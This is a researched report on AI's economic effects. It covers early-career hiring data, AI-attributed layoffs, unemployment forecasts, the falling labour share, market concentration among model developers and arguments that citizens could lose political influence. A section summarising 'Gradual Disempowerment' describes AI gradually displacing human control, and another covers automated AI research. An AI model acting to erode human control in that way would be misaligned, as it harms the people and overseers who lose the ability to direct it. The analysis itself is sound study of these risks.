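Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. One rival explanation is interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Firms may hire fewer people when borrowing costs more. In February 2026, the team's follow-up paper *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but hardly exposed to AI.

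In August they added that the gap had kept widening long after rates peaked. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for several possible causes:

| Adjusted for | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
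| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. This answers the objection well but not completely, because the measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses pre-2020 data and does not distinguish young workers from older ones.

Adjusting for education matters much more, halving the gap. The gap that remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance. But it isn't clear whether researchers should adjust for education. If AI is best at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. Graduates may instead be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and without the adjustment researchers would wrongly attribute that to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range.

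Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs also followed different paths before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, up to mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it was already back to its 2018 and 2019 level. A simple return to normal should have ended there, but relative employment fell about another 17 points.

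But something other than AI probably caused part of the later fall too. When the team compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. That makes sense, because the models of 2022 and 2023 could do little work unaided. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet in which job advertisements also fell more in exposed occupations, but this began in 2022 before ChatGPT was released, too early for AI to be the cause.

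National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it was 2.2 points, small enough to be chance. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical US firms, and more of their staff do exposed work. The two sources show similar gaps, over 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than the others. Changes in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration may account for some of this.

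Tucker, at the Census Bureau, analysed government records by age and industry and found a trend in the same direction as the ADP data. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. The decline in office industries therefore looks real, but the 19% figure does not apply to the whole economy.

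### Graduates in the summer of 2026

New graduates often start in junior office jobs, so they should be among the first to suffer if AI is replacing such work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this effect among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate.

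Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, because a new class is looking for work. So Fairlie and Wu compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI to make an effect visible.

Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in unemployment among young graduates. It went up in June and then began to fall, as it normally does. It did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. This made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

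They did find some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler had already found, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Perhaps firms are less willing to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat that analysis with the ADP data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement seems to come from differences in the data.

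### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Studies of exposure compare occupations by how much AI could affect them, whether or not a given employer uses it. A more direct test compares employers that use AI with those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark in 2025. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), they found a similar fall in early-career employment, but it was unrelated to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, their employment should have fallen most at the firms that used it.

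This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI, but such comparisons also have problems. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a fast-growing firm may buy AI and hire people in the same year, which would hide any jobs that AI replaced. A firm without AI may stop hiring because it expects to use AI soon, or because it has lost customers to a rival that already uses it. The Danish study also predates the more capable models of 2026.

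Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison because ADP does not reveal which firms are in the data, so they compared US states instead. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where adoption is at an early stage. The bank Goldman Sachs also found that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. But states and industries differ in many other ways, so these patterns are weaker evidence than a good comparison of firms would be.

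### How these findings can all be true

If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a restaurant instead, employment in jobs exposed to AI is lower but unemployment is no higher. Many young people may have made a change like this, since growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in exposed ones in the ADP sample. Some will earn less or be unable to use their training. Others may have found the work they wanted at small firms and start-ups, which the sample hardly covers.

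The shortfall in the ADP data was already 15% in July 2025 and grew to 19% by June 2026. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with earlier summers in which exposed jobs were already falling behind, and a slow decline over several years would not produce a sudden rise in one summer. The household survey also reaches few people in such a narrow age group, so it could miss a modest rise.

National totals are even less likely to show an effect, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and, as Lichtenberg reports, only a quarter of US workplaces use AI. Consistent with this, the Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of occupations was broadly stable (cited by Karger and colleagues). Eckhardt and Goldschlag even found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI (cited by Brookings).

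AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, mainly since 2024, but not by enough to raise unemployment noticeably. The Danish result is the main reason to doubt that AI has reduced this hiring at all.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A much larger estimate made the news in November 2026. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should have. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as saying that firms never hired people for these jobs "in the first place", rather than laying them off.

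The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs is the gap between projected and actual employment, not a count of observed job losses. Extending the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 out to 2026 gives about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the line. A slowdown in white-collar employment growth of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, unrelated to AI, would explain the whole gap. An ageing population or lower immigration might have slowed growth by that much. Even if the line is right, it doesn't show why employment fell below it. The researchers point to higher interest rates and to firms that hired too many people during the pandemic.

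Their other figures are more informative. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, so a general slump does not explain the fall. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% lower in the year to June 2026 than its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the ADP evidence on hiring, but the fall in white-collar employment began in early 2023 and probably had causes other than AI at first.

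### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly one in 300 of the 1.6 million or so layoffs that employers make each month for all reasons.

The true number could be higher because, as Lichtenberg points out, the count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which seem to account for most of the decline among young workers. Using its own model, which does not rely on what companies say, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

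The number could also be too high, because companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Replacing staff with AI may sound modern to investors, whereas falling sales or too much hiring sounds like bad management. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, says that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in technology companies, so he has reasons to defend AI, but the point that companies can use AI as a scapegoat is fair.

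A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, the money for those roles is going to AI. These cuts depend on how much companies invest in AI, so they could stop if the spending stopped, even if the models kept improving.

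The monthly figures show how unreliable employers' stated reasons for job cuts are. In Challenger's data, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, but a few big announcements, or a change in what companies thought would sound good, could explain the swing.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. This figure is not comparable with the 208,000 layoffs, which are a count of announcements rather than a departure from a trend. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off copywriters could do them.

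### What forecasters expect

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most alarming of the well-known forecasts. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. For unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030, the end of that period, the number of unemployed Americans would have to grow by about 250,000 a month, more than twenty times the monthly job loss in Goldman's model.

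Such a rise should be visible well before 2030. For unemployment to reach 10% while employers kept laying off 1% of their workers each month, the share of unemployed people who find a job each month would have to fall from 24%, as in the earlier example, to 9%. If unemployment is still below 10% in May 2030, the forecast will have failed, although Amodei said only that the rise "could" happen and gave no probability. Richard Hanania, a political writer, says that so far "you have to try really hard to see any progression toward that point."

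Anthropic's own economists have been more cautious. The company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market, as reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But in September the company outlined three levels of disruption, which could take four years according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). These are scenarios, so no data could prove them wrong unless Anthropic also said how likely each one was.

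Karger and colleagues asked a wider range of people for forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their panel included 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

| Scenario | Software work AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% |
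| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47% |
| Rapid | Better than all freelance software engineers | 14% |

The scenarios also cover research, creative work and robots, and an ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists thought moderate or rapid progress was more likely than not, but they expected the economy in 2030 to stay close to past trends. They pointed out that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres take years to build.

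Even in the rapid scenario, the economists did not forecast mass unemployment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, puts their forecast for the unemployment rate at 6%, below the level after the 2008 financial crisis. The economists instead expected more people to leave the workforce. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one was 62.6% in 2025, and in the rapid scenario they expected it to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

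That is a much bigger change than the unemployment rate suggests. With 55% of adults in the workforce and 6% of those unemployed, about 52% of adults would have jobs, compared with about 60% today. The economists were very unsure, and their 80% range for the workforce in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61% of adults.

These forecasts will be hard to test. The one for the rapid scenario can be tested only if AI reaches that scenario by 2030. If it does, and unemployment is 12% or the workforce hasn't shrunk at all, the economists will have been wrong about AI's effects. Because an ageing population also shrinks the workforce, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs would be a better measure of AI's effect. Some of the probabilities already look out of date, given how much software work models can now do. But faster progress may not settle the argument, since the experts in Karger and colleagues'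 study disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

Other economists expect a lot of disruption but no lasting mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the economist Guy Berger says he is reasonably confident that AI will not keep unemployment at or above its 2009 to 2013 levels for longer than that period lasted. He expects jobs to change over years or decades, sometimes suddenly and painfully for workers, and recessions to remain the main cause of high unemployment. He notes that software developers' share of US employment has risen over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than most. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, similarly expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as AI takes over the core of their work.

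Only more than five years of very high unemployment would prove Berger wrong, so his forecast can't be disproved before the 2030s. A better early test might be whether people who lose AI-exposed jobs find work again at similar pay. In a discouraging early sign, Goldman Sachs finds that workers aged 35 and over are suffering most from AI layoffs, with job searches taking about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The ADP study might miss this because it tracks how many people have jobs, not what happens to those who lose them.

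Goldman expects low hiring and low layoffs to continue through 2027, and AI to displace more workers after that. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers in total. Most displaced workers eventually find other jobs, so unemployment would rise by less than 9 percentage points. In the earlier example, where unemployment starts at 4%, it would rise to about 4.3% if the 9% were displaced evenly over ten years, or about 5.4% if this happened over two years.

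Briggs, of Goldman Sachs, thinks a recession would speed up the loss of jobs to AI. Routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator declined in steps during the US recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. If AI follows the same pattern, the lack of disruption in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession. The prediction would be wrong if jobs exposed to AI fell no further than others in that recession, or if they recovered when it ended.

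## How could AI concentrate wealth and market power?

AI could make a country much less equal even if everyone who wants a job still has one. If profits grow faster than pay, more of the national income goes to people who own companies, machines and data centres. A few companies might also dominate the AI industry, and could then overcharge everyone who depends on their models.

AI could concentrate wealth without concentrating market power, or the reverse. If thousands of competing firms sold AI that replaced workers, no AI company would be especially powerful, but owners of capital as a group would still gain at workers' expense. Conversely, an industry with very few firms may hardly affect inequality if it is small. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, which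 adds very little to the gap between rich and poor.

### When income moves from workers to owners

Most people live mainly on their pay, while income from capital goes mostly to the wealthy. Suppose that the richest tenth of a country's people receive 30% of all labour income and 70% of all capital income. If the labour share is 60%, their share of total income is:

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%

If the labour share falls to 20%, their share rises to:

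0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%

| Labour share | Richest tenth's share of all income | Growth in total income needed to leave everyone else no poorer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | None |
| 50% | 50% | 8% |
| 30% | 58% | 29% |
| 20% | 62% | 42% |
| 0% | 70% | 80% |

If the labour share fell to 20%, the other nine-tenths of the population would get 38% of all income instead of 54%. Total income would have to grow by 42% to leave them with as much as before. AI might well bring that much growth, so most people could become richer even as their share of income shrank. Similarly, in Restrepo's model the labour share vanishes although total wages do not fall.

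This example assumes that the richest tenth always own the same share of the capital, so they can never get more than 70%. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated too.

### Why the gap might keep growing

In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less. Workers earned more because they became scarcer relative to capital.

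Suppose owners have $100 of capital that earns $10 a year, and they double it to $200. If the return drops from 10% to 4%, they earn only $8 a year. If it drops only to 8%, they earn $16. How far the return drops depends on how easily capital can replace labour, and the evidence suggests that it has not been easy. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that reached this conclusion for the United States, and note that capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

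Robots that could build, run and repair other robots would change this, because adding machines would no longer require adding workers. Returns on capital would not fall as capital grew, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. That outcome requires AI and robots that can do practically all work, but the smaller falls in the labour share shown in the table could happen much earlier.

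Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to 0.75. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and AI does little to make an ordinary house more productive. About 42% of Americans own no shares at all. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income figure could reach about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

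If the rich also saved more or earned higher returns, inequality would keep rising. If one family has ten times as much capital as another, and its capital grows by 6% a year while the other family's grows by 4%, it will have 26 times as much after 50 years and 67 times as much after a century. Today the poorer family's children can narrow the gap by working, and one of them might found a successful company. In a fully automated economy, wages would be a tiny part of income, and AI would found new companies on behalf of whoever already owned it.

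The rich will probably earn higher returns than small savers, because some of the best investments are closed to small savers. Private companies, including many AI start-ups, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. A very rich investor can buy a stake in one directly, but an American with an ordinary pension account can't. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could also help small savers by making it cheaper to pool their money or to work out what a private company is worth.

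Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have often grown quickly by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. If factories no longer needed workers, a large workforce would not attract investment. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

### Would capital take everything?

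In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. People stop adding to capital when the return no longer compensates them for waiting and for the value their machines lose. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year because better ones come out, and savers want 3% for waiting, the chip has to earn 33% a year. For capital to grow without limit, returns would have to stay above that level however much capital there was. The fast progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete, so he thinks accumulation could stop with capital getting 70% or 80% of income.

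This is a good objection to the idea that labour's share must fall to zero, but the outcome would still be quite unequal. In the example above, a capital share of 70% to 80% gives the richest tenth 58% to 62% of all income, which is half to two-thirds of the way from 46% to the maximum of 70%. Albrecht also considers only how income divides between labour and capital, not the differences in saving and returns that make inequality compound.

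Albrecht also disagrees with Trammell and Patel about the remedy. They think only a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world, could prevent extreme inequality. He replies that the tax would lead people to save less, so workers would have fewer machines to work with and would earn less. That is a serious problem while most people still live on wages, but it would matter less in a fully automated economy, where hardly anyone would earn wages.

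Capital might also become so plentiful that it earns very little. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), an economics blog post, quotes the economist Garett Jones imagining that capital becomes free, like air, so its owners earn nothing. The post presents this as a thought experiment rather than a prediction, but a milder version is plausible. If machines make ten times as many goods and prices fall by 95%, people spend half as much on those goods as before, and could spend the savings on things only humans can provide, such as live concerts.

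In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human performers could in theory push labour's share of income towards 100%, but he doubts that it will. Beaches, antiques and patented inventions will stay scarce too, and the money spent on them goes to their owners. In a lawsuit or an arms race, each side may keep spending on machines to outdo the other, however much both already have. Human entertainment also takes time, and people may not spend an evening at a play if a machine offers much better entertainment.

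He adds that the arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the US economy, and their wages less than 0.6%. Teaching and care employ far more workers, but people may choose AI there too if it does the job better, as with Restrepo's AI doctor.

### The US labour share in 2026

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees got less than half. The other 50.4% includes profits, but also some taxes, the earnings of the self-employed and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

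A second official measure covers businesses outside farming and includes the work of the self-employed. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

AI cannot have caused most of the decline in the labour share, which was around 63% for much of the late twentieth century and began its long fall in the early 2000s, two decades before ChatGPT. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, a 2026 blog post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists explanations that researchers have studied, including technological change, the rise of very profitable "superstar" firms, and bigger gaps between firms' prices and their costs. GDN Online adds weaker unions and globalisation.

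The New York Fed economists estimate that the labour share has fallen by 1.6 percentage points since before the pandemic. They found that this fall resembles those during earlier recoveries and came entirely from changes within industries, not from the growth of industries with low labour shares. AI could lower the labour share within industries, but so could weaker unions.

It is unusual for the labour share to fall while unemployment is low, since workers can normally bargain for more when employers are short of staff. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a post in the newsletter econjared, makes this point and finds that the decline remains when adjusted for measurement bias. Some economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) think AI is partly responsible. One says companies are spending heavily on data centres, with the returns going mostly to shareholders, and another says higher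 productivity lets firms put off hiring.

Both explanations are plausible, and the one about data centres could hold even if AI replaced no one. But even if AI caused the whole fall of 1.6 points, its effect on inequality would be small. In the example of the richest tenth, their share of income would rise by about 0.6 points.

### Why AI may end up with few suppliers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) analyses the market for foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many uses. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on the most advanced models had been roughly tripling every year. At that rate, a leading model would cost nearly $4 billion to train in 2026.

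Training an AI model costs far more than using it to answer a question, which favours companies with many customers. If training costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $10 a year, a developer with 10 million users must earn $110 from each of them to cover its costs in a year. A rival with 100 million users needs only $20 from each. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and edit text, so a large developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

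Training costs limit how many developers can survive. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer has to spend $20 billion a year on training. The market can then support five developers. If training costs double and the market doesn't grow, it can support only two. Korinek and Vipra see no way to tell whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

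Compute is another bottleneck. Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, according to a bank's estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite, and several other stages of chipmaking are also close to monopolies. The cloud companies that buy these chips and rent out computing time largely control how they are used. Google already makes its own AI chips, and in 2024 Amazon and Microsoft were designing theirs. Such chips weaken Nvidia's hold, but they also make already very large companies less dependent on others.

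The cloud companies also finance AI developers. By 2024 Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive supplier of cloud computing, while Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic. Microsoft was also building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warn that it could have used its position to "strangle" OpenAI. Google and Microsoft can put their own models into the email and office software that millions of people already use. A small developer may therefore have to rent compute from one competitor and reach its customers through another's products.

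The talent needed to build models is scarce too, and big companies can acquire it without buying the firms that employ it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Competition authorities looked into whether the deal was in effect a takeover.

Developers can also train on their users' conversations, so having more users may improve the model and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is real but not the main reason models get better. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that it can even help smaller rivals if extra data soon stops making much difference to the leader.

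Data about the individual customer may give a more lasting advantage. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans distinguishes the data a model learns from, which he compares to textbooks, from the data it needs to make a particular prediction. If two assistants run on identical models, the one that can read a customer's email and calendar will be more useful, so the customer would lose something by switching to the other.

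AI companies may also profit from information that other people paid to produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A newspaper may spend months on an investigation and earn little from readers who get the findings from a chatbot. Most of the value then goes to companies with the capital to collect and exploit information on a large scale. But copying also hurts the developers of leading AI models, because rivals can train on those models' answers.

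### Signs of competition

So far the leading AI companies have not been able to keep a large lead over their rivals. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers, the top model could be expected to beat the second-best only 52% of the time and the fifth-best 57% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the frontier.

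Prices have fallen too. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of text by 92% within 18 months of releasing GPT-4, and many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. This is good for customers, but it may not last. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms also competed fiercely and lost money for years, until the few survivors could charge monopoly prices. OpenAI also still had a significant lead in users and revenue in September 2024, although its rivals' models were about as good.

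Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what leading AI companies can charge. The best of them are some months behind the best private models, so no company can charge much for abilities that were new a year ago. Meta could afford to give its models away because it earned its money from advertising and had entered the market late. Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models will be enough to spread power widely, since private models may keep their lead and running a large model still costs money.

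### If AI did the research

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one. AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and its better model doubles the speed of its research while its rival's model speeds up research by only 50%. In a year, the leader makes what would have been 24 months of progress at the old pace and its rival makes 18, so the lead grows from three months of progress to nine.

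This works only if further progress does not get harder too quickly. If it does, the leader will slow down first and its rival may catch up. The leader might also sell access to its best model, which other developers could then use for their own research. But it would have good reason to keep that model to itself, at least for a while.

Of the signs of competition, the close race between several developers is the least likely to survive automated research. If research went twice as fast, a developer six months behind would have twice as much progress to catch up on. A developer with no close rival could charge a great deal for its newest model, or refuse to sell it. Open-weight models would still hold down the price of older abilities, so prices for familiar tasks would probably keep falling.

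The need for chips might preserve some competition. AI researchers need compute for their experiments, and no model can build a chip factory quickly, so a rival with more compute could make up for a weaker model. Newcomers would also have less need to hire skilled staff, since anyone with enough chips could run AI researchers instead. The number of leading developers might then depend mainly on how many companies or governments controlled very large amounts of compute.

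Korinek and Vipra think a model able to improve itself without human help could give its owner a large monopoly. If that model could also do any kind of work, its market would be the whole economy. Much of the capital income that went to a tenth of the population in the earlier example could then go to the shareholders of one company.

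## Would citizens lose political influence if their work were no longer needed?

If AI sends most income to the owners of capital, voters could still elect a government that taxes those owners and shares out the money. Several writers doubt that voters would keep this power. They think governments serve citizens largely because they need them, and that AI could end the need. The argument has four steps:

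1. States and firms depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. That dependence gives people leverage, because they can strike, refuse to pay taxes, disobey orders or revolt.
3. AI does the work instead, so states and firms stop depending on people.
4. Rulers then have less reason to spend money on people or to respect their political rights.

Nobody has to plan a coup for this to happen.

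### Three versions of the argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A government that lives on oil money gains little from educating its people, because it doesn't need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect. Governments now build schools and roads partly because skilled citizens earn more and pay more tax. If AI does the work, governments would have no financial reason for that spending, though parents may still want human teachers. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that didn't.

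Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish between people's explicit control of a state, such as voting, and their implicit control, which comes from the state needing people to run it. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders. AI could remove this implicit control while elections continued as before. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to interpret existing ones, so that votes had less and less effect. Crime might fall and public services might improve, which would make the loss of control harder to notice. Officials and companies would hand over one task after another because AI did it better and those who refused would lose out to competitors, and eventually even the people at the top might lose control.

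In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is more worried about a human elite. Carvalho points out that even feudal lords needed peasants, stewards, butchers and blacksmiths, whereas someone who owned enough robots might not need other people at all. A family that owns a car factory today pays wages and sells cars, and the state taxes both. If the family used the factory to build robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no wages or sales to tax. The elite would also have no material reason to support public health care, pensions or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome.

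| Version | Who loses influence | Who gains it | AI required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | Ordinary people | States, companies and owners of capital | AI that replaces nearly all labour |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Eventually everyone | Perhaps no person at all | Gradual improvement until AI outcompetes people in almost every role |
| Carvalho | Most of the population | A small elite | Human-level AI and capable robots |

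### Why rulers share power

Carvalho draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Workers could riot or stop production. The elite could calm them by promising to spend more on the poor, but it could break that promise once the unrest ended. Giving workers the vote made the promise believable, because they could then elect governments that would keep it. Carvalho argues that AI would weaken the workers' threat, because unrest would not stop production if machines did the work, and AI surveillance would make unrest easier to suppress.

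According to the same theory, the vote was valuable because elites would find it hard to take back, so it should protect people for some time after they have lost the power to revolt. Nobody knows how long, because fear of revolt was part of what made the vote hard to take back. Carvalho also cites research on rivalry within the elite. If politicians extended the vote mainly to beat one another, the decline of workers' leverage would matter less.

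The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and their colleagues developed selectorate theory, which explains how rulers spend money by the number of supporters they need to stay in power. For example, the ruler of a million people might have $100 million to spend on either clinics worth $1,000 to every citizen or cash for supporters. If the ruler needs only 10,000 officers and officials, each could get $10,000 in cash and would prefer that to the clinics. If the ruler needs 500,000 voters, each could get only $200, so the clinics would win more support. The more supporters rulers need, the more they therefore tend to spend on services for everyone instead of payoffs.

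AI could help a dictator by replacing most of the 10,000 officers and officials. It would not directly change the position of an elected leader, who needs the support of about half the voters whether or not they have jobs. According to this theory, citizens lose influence only if AI changes whose support a ruler needs.

Weapons have changed how concentrated power is before. Drago and Laine cite work by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could have weapons made from it. Iron later let states arm a large part of the population, after which power became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. Armies of drones could have the opposite effect.

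### Does oil harm democracy?

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, because their governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of national output. He then checked whether oil reliance predicted a country's score five years later, adjusting for income, previous score, the size of the Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of output, scored 1.5 points lower because of it.

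To explain oil's effect on democracy, Ross also tested an old theory that people demand a say in government when they have to pay for it, as they did in early modern England. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But Ross counted personal and corporate taxes together, so we can't infer from his result what would happen in a state that taxes AI companies and hardly taxes workers. He also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy.

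Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A badly governed country may also rely on oil because its other industries have failed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource wealth grew. Ross had already reported in a footnote that the effect of oil in his own data was not statistically significant when he compared each country with its own past.

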